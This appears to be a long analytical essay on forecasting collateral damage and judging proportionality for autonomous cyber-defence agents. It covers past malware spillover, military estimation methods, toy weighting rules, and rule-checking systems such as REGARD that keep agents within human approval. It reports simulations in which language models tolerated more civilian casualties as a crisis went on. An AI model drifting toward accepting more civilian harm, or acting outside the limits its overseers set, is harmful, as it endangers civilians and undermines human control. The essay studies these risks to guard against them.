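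Few of those computers were harmed beyond the infection itself. Stuxnet altered machinery only where it found particular Siemens control software connected to the right equipment, and it was set to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* (Larsson, 2025), a review of 74 papers, mentions both these failsafes and the "considerable civilian impact" of its spread. These are compatible because malware can spread to many machines and do its main damage on very few. Stuxnet's designers could have foreseen that thousands of strangers would have to pay to find and remove it, a cost that most of the Tallinn experts would leave out of the legal assessment.

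NotPetya had no comparable limit. On June 27, 2017, attackers distributed it through an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used to file taxes. It spread through each company's internal network using stolen passwords and known Windows flaws, and scrambled disks in a way victims could not reverse. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The malware reportedly reached Russia too, though the Irregular Warfare Initiative notes that nobody has tried to quantify the harm there.

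Damage outside Ukraine was easy to foresee, because NotPetya spread through Ukrainian tax software. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine filed taxes there, and many of those offices shared a network with headquarters. Nobody could have predicted the $10 billion total, because it depended on details that no attacker could have known. For example, Maersk recovered a crucial part of its network records from one computer in Ghana, which had escaped the malware because a power cut had taken it offline.

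The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network began on February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The attackers entered the network's management system and sent commands that overwrote memory in customers' modems. Viasat reported that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The company shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity.

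The direct effects abroad were easy to foresee, because KA-SAT sold internet access across Europe and the attackers had reached the system that controlled the modems. The effect on the turbines was harder to foresee, because a modem's address doesn't reveal what its owner uses it for. But the attackers could safely guess that some of the tens of thousands of modems served more than a household.

In all three cases, the designers could know beforehand what would trigger the damage, how the operation would reach other systems and roughly how hard recovery would be, but not what each victim depended on or whether its backups worked. An attacker can therefore often foresee the kind of harm but not how much there will be. Even estimates made afterwards are imprecise. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy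 between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016.

These are also three of the most notorious operations, so they probably caused more spillover than most. The Irregular Warfare Initiative writes that unintended effects have remained limited, despite the fear they inspire.

### How militaries estimate damage from bombs

Armed forces have much more developed methods for forecasting harm from bombs and shells than from cyber operations. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) describes the American method, which the Joint Chiefs have since updated. Their course syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) cites a July 2024 edition and allots five days to qualify an analyst.

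The method relies on a collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon poses an unacceptable risk to civilians. The radius includes an allowance for error. If 90% of a weapon's shots land within 3 meters of the aim point, and the target's position is known to within 4 meters with the same confidence, the combined error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 meters. An analyst draws the radius around the target. If no civilian object lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise it is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level:

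1. **Initial analysis.** Confirm the target and its use, look for hazards such as chemicals, and apply one large radius that covers nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory.
2. **General analysis.** Apply a radius for precision-guided weapons.
3. **Weaponeering.** Apply a radius for the particular weapon and fuze.
4. **Refined analysis.** Consider how nearby buildings are constructed, and restrict the weapon further, for instance by making a guided bomb explode inside the target or underground.
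5. **Casualty analysis.** Estimate how many civilians the attack would harm, using population density, and compare the result with a limit in the ROE. Above the limit, the decision goes to a higher authority.

The thresholds limit physical effects that engineers can measure by detonating warheads. In the first three levels, the method keeps the risk of serious wounds below 10% for a person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4, it keeps expected structural damage to civilian buildings from the blast below 1%.

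Even so, the forecast has large gaps. It assumes that weapons work as designed and leaves out secondary explosions and people who happen to be passing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, which calculating a radius cannot prevent. The method does allow for some knock-on effects. When an attack might release a chemical cloud or breach a dam, specialists model where the cloud or water would go and who would be in its path.

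### Why the method transfers badly to networks

The 2015 instruction excludes cyber operations from this method and states that no joint alternative existed. It directs commands to develop one with US Cyber Command, using the same basic questions about the target's identity, the civilians within range, less harmful options, expected casualties and who should decide.

The second question is the hardest, because a cyber operation has no blast radius. The Joint Chiefs suggest that the number of links to the next system, or similar code, may matter more than a thousand miles of distance. Similar code is especially hard to account for, because two machines that never exchange a message may both fail if self-spreading malware reaches each of them and exploits a flaw they share.

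Romanosky and Goldman (2016), in *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?*, write that conventional damage is relatively easy to assess partly because the weapons are well understood and the definitions are settled. Cyber operations lack both advantages, and dependencies between networks are often invisible from outside. For example, a blood bank might use a scheduling company that looks up addresses through a service on the shared server. The blood bank has no contract with the hosting company and may never have heard of it, and an aerial photograph would not show the dependency.

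Effects also vary with configuration. A warhead does much the same damage to two similar walls, but a single setting might determine whether a forced shutdown leaves a server ready to restart in a minute or with a corrupted database. Testing the operation on a copy helps only if the copy is recent and has the same settings. The Joint Chiefs want the imagery behind a bombing estimate to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but a copy of a virtual machine can be out of date within the hour if the hosting company rents the machine to someone else.

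Planners have better ways to reduce harm than to measure it. They can change an operation's code or timing, much as they would change a bomb's fuze, or choose one option over another. Larsson describes a proposal to encrypt data reversibly, as ransomware does, so that the attacker could later undo the damage to civilians.

### Published methods for cyber effects

Larsson says there is little unclassified research on estimating cyber collateral damage, and the papers in the review don't share a definition of the term. Some adapt a US questionnaire into qualitative questions to answer before an attack, while others rate effects along dimensions such as time and geography. A 2020 CCDCOE handbook has an annex on estimating cyber collateral effects, and the US Department of Defense's list of tasks for its cyber workforce includes helping to develop a method for estimating them.

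*Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2019) is one of the more detailed proposals. It deliberately resembles the five levels for bombs because the commanders who would use it already know those. Its phases are to validate the target; analyze its hardware, software and connections; estimate the intended effects; estimate the collateral effects; and look for ways to reduce them.

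For each collateral effect, the planner records what kind of harm it is and what it would affect, then rates four things:

- **Spread:** the target alone, its network, a nation, a region or the world.
- **Duration:** from less than an hour to three years.
- **Severity:** how bad the effect would be.
- **Probability:** none, low (up to 25%), moderate (up to 50%), high (up to 75%) or very high.

Finally, the planner marks the collateral damage as accepted, tolerated or not accepted. For option D, a planner might enter "loss of service, civilian software, one hour to one day," but would have to guess the severity without knowing who the customers are. Recording such guesses on the form lets a commander question them, but doesn't make them more accurate.

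Maathuis and colleagues interviewed 18 military commanders while designing the method. They then tried it on a fictional war in a focus group of nine military experts and in meetings with four more. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020) presents a later, partly automated version. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets an input be partly "moderate" and partly "high", and also advises on proportionality. Four experts evaluated it on two cases.

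Tests of this kind can show whether officers find a method usable and its answers sensible, but not how often a 30% forecast comes true. Measuring that would require making many forecasts before real operations and comparing them with what happened, and Maathuis and colleagues note that secrecy limits the available data. An agent could help by recording a forecast before every action, including mild ones on its own network, where its owner can check the result.

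### Harm from purely defensive steps

Internal defensive measures need forecasts too. Britain's National Audit Office found that the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017 disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. More than half of those trusts had no infection, but some of them had shut down email and other systems as a precaution.

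Option B could do similar harm. Suppose the hospital sends the brigade urgent evacuation requests at random times, on average one every ten hours, and has no other way to reach it. A 20-minute block has a 1 − e^(−1/30) chance, or about 3%, of stopping at least one request. If someone forgets to remove the block and it lasts a day, the chance is 1 − e^(−2.4), or about 91%. The agent's action is the same in both cases, so any forecast for B has to include how long the block will last.

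A working telephone line would reduce both figures, but there may not be one in a war. In ICRC's *Cyber Warfare*, the Red Cross lawyer Tilman Rodenhäuser notes that fighting has often already damaged hospitals and the power and water systems they depend on. A cut-off that would only be a nuisance in peacetime may therefore disable the last system still working. Even option A could delay a delivery of medicine, though the brigade can at least check its own schedule before isolating the computers that manage it.

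### The 60 customers on the shared server

Suppose that 3 of the 60 customers run essential services, and that for each of them, shutting down the server has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, such as a patient missing urgent treatment. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance of no serious harm is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, or about 27%.

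An agent that checked each customer separately would see three risks of 10%, each "low" on the probability scale that Maathuis and colleagues use. On the same scale, the risk of the operation as a whole is "moderate." ROE that set a limit per customer would therefore permit much more risk than ROE that applied the same limit to the whole operation.

The assumption that services fail independently is convenient but often poor. The Council of Economic Advisers observes that companies share vulnerabilities, which makes the threats to them correlated, and that damage can spill over to firms linked to the original victim. For example, the three services might all rely on the same backup provider. The table compares independent failures with two alternatives. In the partly linked case, a shared backup has a 5% chance of failing and harming all three services, and the rest of each service's 10%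 risk is independent. In the fully linked case, either all three suffer harm or none does.

| Failures | At least one harmed | All three harmed | Average number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Partly linked | 19% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Fully linked | 10% | 10% | 0.3 |

Linking the failures makes it less likely that any harm occurs but makes the worst outcome far more likely, by a factor of 100 in the last row. The average doesn't change, so a commander who sees only the average can't tell these situations apart. The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause but doesn't specify which of these numbers a commander should use.

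The 10% is a guess. If the true figure for each service were 5%, the chance of at least one independent harm would fall to 14%; at 20%, it would rise to 49%.

Not knowing who the customers are is a bigger problem than any of this. Assuming the 10% risk and independent failures, the result depends on how many of the 60 customers run essential services.

| Essential services among the 60 | Chance of at least one serious harm |
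|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

Customers don't choose hosting companies at random, so essential services tend to cluster on certain servers. A company that specializes in health care could have 30 customers running essential services on one machine, while a company that hosts video games might have none. If one customer in 20 runs an essential service across the whole hosting industry, the agent might reasonably expect three on a server with 60 customers. But suppose this server has a 90% chance of hosting no essential services and a 10% chance of hosting 30. The average is still three, yet the chance of at least one serious harm is only about 10%, and any such harm would probably affect several services at once. The agent probably can't learn which kind of company it is dealing with by scanning the server from outside, but it might find out from the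 company's website.

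## Whether proportionality can be computed

After someone forecasts how option D would affect the shared server's 60 customers, a commander still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. People disagree about whether software could ever make that judgment. For simplicity, we assume that shutting down the server counts as an attack, that the server is a lawful target, and that neutrality is no obstacle.

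### The rule word by word

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." Rule 113 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies almost the same words to cyber attacks.

| Words | Meaning | Option D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Harm that a reasonable attacker would foresee, whether or not it happens | The outage, plus any foreseeable knock-on effects |
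| Incidental | A side effect of attacking a lawful target; aiming at civilians breaches distinction, however slight the harm | The outage is a side effect, because the attack aims at the enemy's use of the server |
| Excessive | Undefined | The disputed part |
| Concrete and direct | Substantial and fairly close in time; a vague hope of shortening the war doesn't count | The malware stops receiving commands tonight |
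| Anticipated | What the attacker reasonably expected to gain, even if the attack gains nothing | The advantage still counts if the malware unexpectedly finds a second server |

JINSA's *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality* argues that "excessive" suggests a much greater imbalance than "disproportionate", which in everyday English describes harm somewhat greater than the benefit. JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes military ties between the United States and Israel, has an interest in a permissive reading, but this one fits the text. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets an even higher bar for a war crime, requiring harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall advantage.

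"Excessive" civilian harm is not the same as extensive harm. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that extensive harm could be lawful if the expected military advantage was great enough, and that slight harm could be unlawful if the expected advantage was negligible. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, however, the treaty never justifies extensive civilian harm.

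### The reasonable commander

Lawyers apply the rule by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information available then. The standard is often credited to a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of a UN tribunal. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injuries, or that commanders from different countries would always agree in close cases. It left those values to the reasonable commander without specifying them.

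The rule against hindsight covers this judgment as well as the forecast, because nobody can act on facts that emerge later. Suppose a commander checks the hosting company's customer list, finds 60 small online shops, and approves option D. If one of the shops turns out to have been secretly relaying emergency calls, the approval may still have been reasonable. The approval would be much harder to defend if the commander had the list and never opened it. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* quotes the committee's requirement that commanders "set up an effective intelligence gathering system."

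An agent's logs could help later reviewers, but the agent can't be the reasonable commander. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites law professor Marco Sassòli's point that the law of armed conflict addresses only human beings. The legal question is therefore whether the people who deployed the agent could reasonably expect its attacks to comply with that law.

### The case against a formula

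The argument that nobody can reduce proportionality to a formula has four premises:

1. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.
2. The law supplies no exchange rate between them.
3. The advantage depends on a campaign that the agent can't see.
4. Somebody must be able to justify the judgment to others.

Commanders compare harms and gains that have no common unit, though no table converts hours of lost service into minutes gained against malware. A commander who approves one strike expected to kill two civilians, and refuses another expected to kill five for the same gain, has revealed something about how many deaths they would accept for that gain, without writing it down. Governments make similar comparisons when they set speed limits. The lack of a common unit shows that the comparison expresses a value judgment, so an agent could not discover the right answer by collecting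 more data about the server.

Policy can supply a number where the law gives no rate, as US forces have done with the casualty limits in their rules for bombing. Drinkall explains that a strike above the limit needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president. The legal scholar Gregory McNeal, working from leaked documents and testimony, put the limit at 30 expected civilian deaths for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

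A ceiling like this determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Twenty-nine expected deaths could be excessive for a minor target, and 31 might not be for a vital one. Deaths are also the wrong unit for most cyber operations. A staff could give an agent a separate ceiling for each kind of harm, such as no expected injuries, no more than ten customers offline, and no outage longer than an hour. The staff would then need neither a common unit nor an exchange rate between harms, and option D would fail because it affects 60 customers. But these ceilings would also block D when it would save a field hospital's supplies, and they would let the agent take nine shops offline for a trivial gain. The staff would at least have to add a minimum advantage.

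The premise about the campaign is harder to answer. Stopping the malware is worth much more if the brigade needs fuel for an offensive at dawn than if it plans to stay where it is for a week, and headquarters might not tell a supply network's software about the offensive. The best reply is that a commander can send the agent a score for how much the supplies matter, say 200 until noon tomorrow and 50 after that, without revealing the plan. But the score would be wrong if headquarters postponed the offensive while the enemy was jamming the agent's radio link. An enemy who captured the agent might also guess from a sudden rise to 200 that something was about to happen.

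A formula can leave a better record for justifying a decision than a hunch can. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build ethics into software, points out that a program built on constraints can report which one stopped it. But the survey also considers distinction and proportionality fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore difficult to turn into constraints. A report that "the weight was 0.5" explains what the program did, but not why anyone chose 0.5. A court, or the government of the country where the customers live, would want to hear from whoever chose it, so a formula can provide an adequate justification only if somebody is prepared to defend its numbers.

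### Whether experts agree on the rate

Engineers could also try to estimate the rate by fitting a model to many expert judgments. This works well only if the experts roughly agree.

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens, and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the citizens, changed their answers when the relevant facts changed. But neither group reached reasonable agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the researchers had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military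 value into a permitted number of casualties, "but they couldn't."

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), 331 lawyers and legal academics judged cases of targeted killing. Their judgments followed the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. Both patterns held whether they only balanced benefit against harm or applied a full proportionality test, which also covers whether the killing would work and whether a milder measure would do.

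Surveys may exaggerate the disagreement. In Just Security, Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen objected that another researcher's public survey on collateral damage gave respondents almost no information about the choice of weapon, other chances to strike the target or the wider enemy situation. They also objected that most respondents had no experience of using such information. Statman and colleagues included officers, but their two short scenarios couldn't contain everything a commander would know. More context might reduce or increase the disagreement among officers.

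A model fitted to officers' judgments is hard to interpret when the officers disagree. If half of them would accept two civilian deaths in some case and the other half would accept ten, a model fitted to the average would output six, which none of them chose. An alliance would also have to decide which member countries' officers the model should learn from.

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from good decisions. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, describes a medical program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well because doctors knew the danger and sent them straight to intensive care. An agent trained on past operations could make the same mistake about hospitals. If planners had always taken special care around hospitals, the records would show little harm there, and the agent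 might treat that care as unnecessary.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the 2020 experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding and would be hard for an engineer to use.

In *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, Bohrer observes that reasonable commanders often give harm and advantage different weights, and that the law opts for flexibility over consistency. If every weight within some range is reasonable, a government could choose one and load it into its agents without breaking the law. This is probably the best argument for a formula, but commanders can also use that flexibility to depart from their usual weight in an unusual case, and an agent with a fixed weight couldn't make that adjustment.

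The disagreement also complicates comparisons between agents and people. An agent's inability to identify the correct rate isn't by itself a reason to leave the job to officers, because they can't identify it either. Officers also differ from one another, so any claim that an agent performs as well as an officer has to specify which officer it is being compared with.

### Option D under a toy rule

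A very simple rule shows how much depends on the weight. It forbids an action when weighted harm exceeds military advantage:

forbid if weight × harm > advantage

Shutting down the server would take 60 customers offline for 5 hours, so the harm is 60 × 5 = 300 customer-hours. The staff has scored the advantage of stopping the malware's commands at 200 points. The weight is the number of points of advantage that one customer-hour of harm offsets.

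| Weight | Weighted harm | Advantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 200 | Permitted |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | Forbidden |

The result changes at a weight of 200 ÷ 300, or about 0.67. Both rows describe the same server, malware and forecast, so an engineer could not work out which row is right by learning more about them. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on responsibility for civilian harm in human-AI teams, makes the general point that parameters coded into an AI system can raise or lower the civilian harm its users accept. A programmer who changed the weight from 1 to 0.5 in a settings file would be deciding how much civilian harm to accept, possibly without noticing.

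The other numbers depend on choices too. If the staff had doubled the scale and scored the advantage at 400, a weight of 1 would permit D. If the server were back after three hours instead of five, the harm would be 180 customer-hours, and a weight of 1 would also permit D. Adding up customer-hours also treats 60 shops that each lose five hours as equal to one clinic that loses 300 hours, or more than 12 days. A government that counts only physical damage might enter almost nothing for harm, and D would then pass at any plausible weight.

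The rule also gets "excessive" wrong. It would forbid an attack with a weighted harm of 201 and an advantage of 200, although nobody would call that imbalance significant. An engineer might add a margin, so that the rule forbids an attack only if the weighted harm is more than twice the advantage, but then somebody must choose a number for the legal word "excessive" as well as the weight. At a weight of 1, D would pass with this margin, because 300 is less than 400. Halving the weight instead would have the same effect, since 300 > 2 × 200 and 0.5 × 300 > 200 are the same test.

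### Deciding only the clear cases

An agent may not need the right weight if it decides only clear cases. Suppose a government surveys its officers and finds that nearly all of them use weights between 0.2 and 2. With an advantage of 200, the agent could apply these rules:

- **Up to 100 customer-hours:** the attack passes, because even at a weight of 2 the weighted harm is no more than 200.
- **More than 1,000 customer-hours:** the attack fails, because even at a weight of 0.2 the weighted harm is more than 200.
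- **Anything in between:** the agent asks a commander, and refuses if it can't reach one.

Option D, at 300 customer-hours, goes to a commander. Option C does not affect the other customers, so it passes this test, but the agent would still need authority for it.

Having the agent decide only the clear cases is much better than using a single weight, since it doesn't require officers to agree. But the more they disagree, the less useful it is. Here the doubtful cases cover a tenfold range of harm. If the government included every officer with an unusual opinion, the range would widen until the agent sent almost everything to a commander, and if it left some officers out, it would have to say why. The forecast of harm is also uncertain, so the agent should use a high estimate before approving an attack. Caution also puts the brigade at a disadvantage whenever the agent refuses an attack that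 most officers would have approved.

### How language models handle the test

A language model could assess proportionality in words, as an officer would, without an explicit formula. Researchers have begun to test how well such models apply the law, but few of the tests require them to weigh one consideration against another.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The two best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4%. In one sample question, a unit finds a target of "significant" military value whose destruction will probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian casualty rules out the attack,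 or that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can choose the correct answer without assessing whether 15 casualties would be excessive. The experts in the 2020 experiment also understood the principle this well, but they still disagreed about the numbers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to testing the judgment itself. They asked nine models to recommend actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, each annotated by two experts in military law. The models' compliance with the law ranged from 31.0% to 92.0%, and disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations. The worst results came from small models suited to the portable hardware a vehicle might have to carry. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

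Better models won't solve one problem with the scoring. If officers disagree about close cases, two annotators' verdict may be only one of several reasonable ones, and a model that departs from it may be wrong or may match another officer's judgment. A more informative test would put each case to many officers and report where the model's answer falls among theirs.

Consistency over time also matters. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and assigned each available action an expected number of civilian casualties. The average for the actions the models chose rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. Over whole simulations it was 17.6 for Gemini and 28.4 for Llama, so the choice of model affects how much civilian harm is tolerated. The rise during a crisis could be lawful in principle, because more may depend on each attack as a war gets worse.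 It could also mean that the models became less sensitive to civilian deaths as the crisis went on. The averages don't show which explanation is right, and newer models have since overtaken all three. However, a government could run the same simulation with the stakes held constant and see whether the average still rises.

### Margulies on precautions and later review

If experts can't agree on the number, a government can at least regulate how its forces reach a decision and what they do afterward. The legal scholar Amichai Cohen drew this conclusion from the 2020 experiment, and Margulies had earlier developed a version of it for autonomous cyber agents.

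Margulies argues that a state must take feasible precautions wherever a proportionality rule applies, including in self-defense and countermeasures, and accepts that parts of this duty go beyond existing law. Speed is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a state can take many precautions before an incident or after its response. The four kinds of precaution are reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review.

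One example in the argument gives "excessive" a meaning that software can apply. Suppose a state can gain some benefit while causing civilian harm X, and a feasible precaution would give the same benefit with half the harm. Margulies would call the unnecessary half excessive. This test compares harm with harm, so it needs no exchange rate between harm and military advantage. If option C would stop the malware's commands as well as D would, with less harm to civilians, an agent could reject D without scoring the military advantage. Strictly, this test is closer to the duty to choose less harmful means than to proportionality, and it can't determine whether C itself is acceptable, but it would rule out many bad options with little computation.

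Reconnaissance means mapping an adversary's networks in advance, by espionage if necessary. Margulies would make this reconnaissance a duty where feasible. The maps could show the agent who depends on a server. But a force can't map every hosting company in the world in case an enemy rents a machine there. The espionage could also violate sovereignty on the French view, or look like preparation for an attack.

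Coordination means relying on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor. Margulies cites the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software acted on data from a single faulty sensor. An enemy who can fool one method of identifying military networks will find it harder to fool two that work differently, though the benefit shrinks if both were trained on the same data.

Repairs would directly reduce the expected harm. If the brigade's side could reliably help the hosting company restart the server within an hour, the expected harm from D would fall from 300 customer-hours to 60, and D would pass the toy rule even at a weight of 2. Harm that occurs before the repair, such as a missed order for insulin, would still count. Margulies admits that repairs are the least practicable of the four and suggests that a neutral organization could pass on software fixes. An army might be reluctant to explain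 to anyone how it got into the server.

Review should be independent of the chain of command and should include civilian engineers where necessary. The reviewers would vary the agent's inputs to see which ones changed its decision, and designers would retrain an agent that had given one variable too much weight. With the toy rule, varying the inputs would take seconds and would show that the weight had decided the case, but not what the weight should have been.

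Margulies would require an investigation only when there is a plausible violation of international law. That threshold seems too high for an agent. Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, so a reckless decision that happened to hurt nobody is as informative as one that killed someone. Reviewers who looked only at apparent violations would miss most of the reckless decisions that hurt nobody, so they should also examine a random sample of harmless operations.

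Margulies would give states that take these four precautions some leeway if a countermeasure or an act of self-defense did somewhat more harm than strict proportionality allows. The leeway does not extend to proportionality in attack, so a brigade at war could take all four and still launch an excessive attack.

Israel's campaign in Gaza shows why review matters when an army calculates civilian harm by formula. Just Security describes reports that the Israeli military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one. If half of a sector's people seemed to have left, officers assumed that a building with ten residents now held five, and they usually didn't check the building before a strike. The method didn't account for people crowding together for safety, and it depended on working phones during frequent power cuts. The military rarely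 tried to count the dead afterward, so it couldn't find out how accurate its estimates were. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* argues that this breached the duty to take feasible precautions, but adds that the military would probably reply that it had no feasible way to get better information early in the war.

A force that shuts down a server has an easier task, because it can see from outside how long the outage actually lasts. Finding out what the 60 customers lost would take longer, and somebody would have to ask them.

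## Writing rules that an agent can execute

Once a government has settled its weights, limits and approving authorities, someone still has to write them in a form the agent's software can apply. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes software that runs a fixed playbook from an agent that chooses among several permitted responses. A playbook sets the response to each alert in advance, but whoever writes an agent's rules has to exclude bad choices without knowing which choices the agent will consider.

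The simplest solution is to give the agent very few choices. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), defense agents on a test network could run only prepared commands, each with a single argument naming the monitoring program that should carry it out. Such an agent decides only which command to run and where. In the supply network case, it could not delete files from the rented machine (option C), because the brigade has no monitoring program there. But it could still isolate all 400 of the brigade's computers, one permitted command at a time, so even a short list of commands needs rules about when the agent may use them.

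### How REGARD checks an action

*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule system built for cyber defense agents. The system sits between the agent's planner and the part that acts. An expert who knows the organization's systems writes the rules, and the planner has no access to the interface for changing them.

The planner sends REGARD each proposed action with its source and target. In one example, the action is DELETE, the source is the address 1.2.3.4 and the target is /products, a section of a website. REGARD compares these with its rules, each of which has seven fields.

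| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ID | The rule's name | WEB-FE-XSS-1 |
| Source | The user or address behind the action | Any |
| Action type | Create, read, update or delete, or the system's own equivalents | DELETE |
| Scope | The part of the system that the action touches | / (the whole website) |
| Constraint | Allow, deny, or allow with logging | Deny |
| Final action | What the agent does after the check | Return a "not found" error |
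| Handler | Optional code for more complicated checks | None |

The rule's conditions are source, action type and scope. REGARD tests them by matching text patterns with YARA, a tool malware researchers use to find telltale strings in files. Here all three conditions match, so REGARD replaces the deletion with an error message.

If no rule matches, REGARD refuses the action. Its rules therefore form an allow list, as the Sanremo rules do. Panigrahi and colleagues consider an allow list safer than a list of bans.

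If several rules match, REGARD applies the strictest one. For example, if one rule denies all deletions under /users and another allows them under /users/admin, REGARD still refuses to delete anything under /users/admin, so the second rule has no effect. This is cautious, but it rules out writing a ban with an exception. An expert who wants the agent to delete only temporary files has to leave out the general ban, allow deletion of temporary files, and rely on the default to refuse all other deletions.

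Text matching can permit more than the expert intended. The text "10.10.10.20" also occurs inside "10.10.10.200", so permission to act on the first address would cover the second unless the expert marks where the address ends. The four action types can also be misleading, because an agent that may update a file but not delete it can still destroy its contents by overwriting them with zeros.

### What the demonstrations tested

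Panigrahi and colleagues demonstrated REGARD on a website and on a system that manages a network. For each, they wrote two deny rules and described two proposed actions. REGARD rejected all four actions: deleting part of the website, reading from its /admin folder, connecting to a name server, and adding a firewall rule.

The demonstrations trace a proposed action from the planner to a refusal, but they can't show that the rules made any difference. REGARD refuses whatever no rule allows, so it would have refused all four actions with no rules at all. None of the examples includes a permitted action, a conflict between rules or a person's approval. The sample program for the network system has no step that passes on a permitted action, so its list of final actions stays empty even when the matching rule's constraint is "allow". These omissions are understandable in a prototype, but a brigade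 would want to see the agent isolate an infected computer as well as refuse other actions.

### The missing tier for human confirmation

REGARD is designed to distinguish actions the agent may take automatically, actions that need a human operator's confirmation, and actions the agent must never take. But the constraint values it lists are allow, deny, and allow with logging. Allow with logging doesn't provide for confirmation, because an administrator can examine the logged action only after the agent has taken it.

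Panigrahi and colleagues mention that the web interface for managing rules can also ask an administrator for input, and an expert could probably write a handler that does the same. They don't specify who may approve an action, how long REGARD should wait or what happens if nobody answers, all of which a retained rule needs to define.

*Policy Cards* (2025), a proposed format for machine-readable rules, includes the missing value. Its example for an assistant that plans coalition drone missions denies autonomous use of physical force, requires escalation before anyone designates a target, and keeps a permanent record of overrides. Adding a "require escalation" value is easier than deciding what the agent should do while it waits for approval and the malware keeps spreading.

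### Later versions of REGARD

In *IRSKG* (2024), Panigrahi, Mitra and colleagues moved the rules into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. Each rule consists of two nodes and a link, all of which have their own properties. For example, a rule might connect the supply agent to a group of computers with the link "may isolate." The design separates rules about when to respond from ROE, which limit the response. It is meant to support the same three kinds of action as REGARD.

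*REGARD*, a slide presentation by Blakely, Mittal and colleagues on the same project, describes a version that replaces pattern matching with a graph neural network, a program that learns from examples to predict links in a graph. It might recognize that an unfamiliar action resembles a forbidden one, which pattern matching can't do. But a learned program may also fail to apply a rule that plainly fits. If it were right 99.9% of the time and the agent proposed 10,000 actions a day, it would make about 10 wrong decisions daily. The team promised an evaluation "very soon" and left explainability and testing on a live system for later.

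*IRSDA* (Panigrahi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) added a language model. The system divides a network into parts and assigns an agent to each. The agents retrieve relevant logs and ROE from the graph and include them in prompts to the model. The system can then explain its decisions to an analyst in ordinary language, but it can also fail in a new way, because the model can't follow a rule that the agents didn't retrieve. REGARD was cruder, but it compared every action with the whole rule set.

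### Logics of obligation and permission

Philosophers and computer scientists have a more exact way of writing rules, called deontic logic. It has one symbol each for obligation (O), prohibition (F, for "forbidden") and permission (P). The rule "never act on an outside system without approval" becomes:

outside(a) ∧ ¬approved(a) → F(a)

In words, if action *a* takes effect outside the network and nobody has approved it, *a* is forbidden. Forbidding an action is the same as requiring the agent not to take it, so F(a) means O(¬a).

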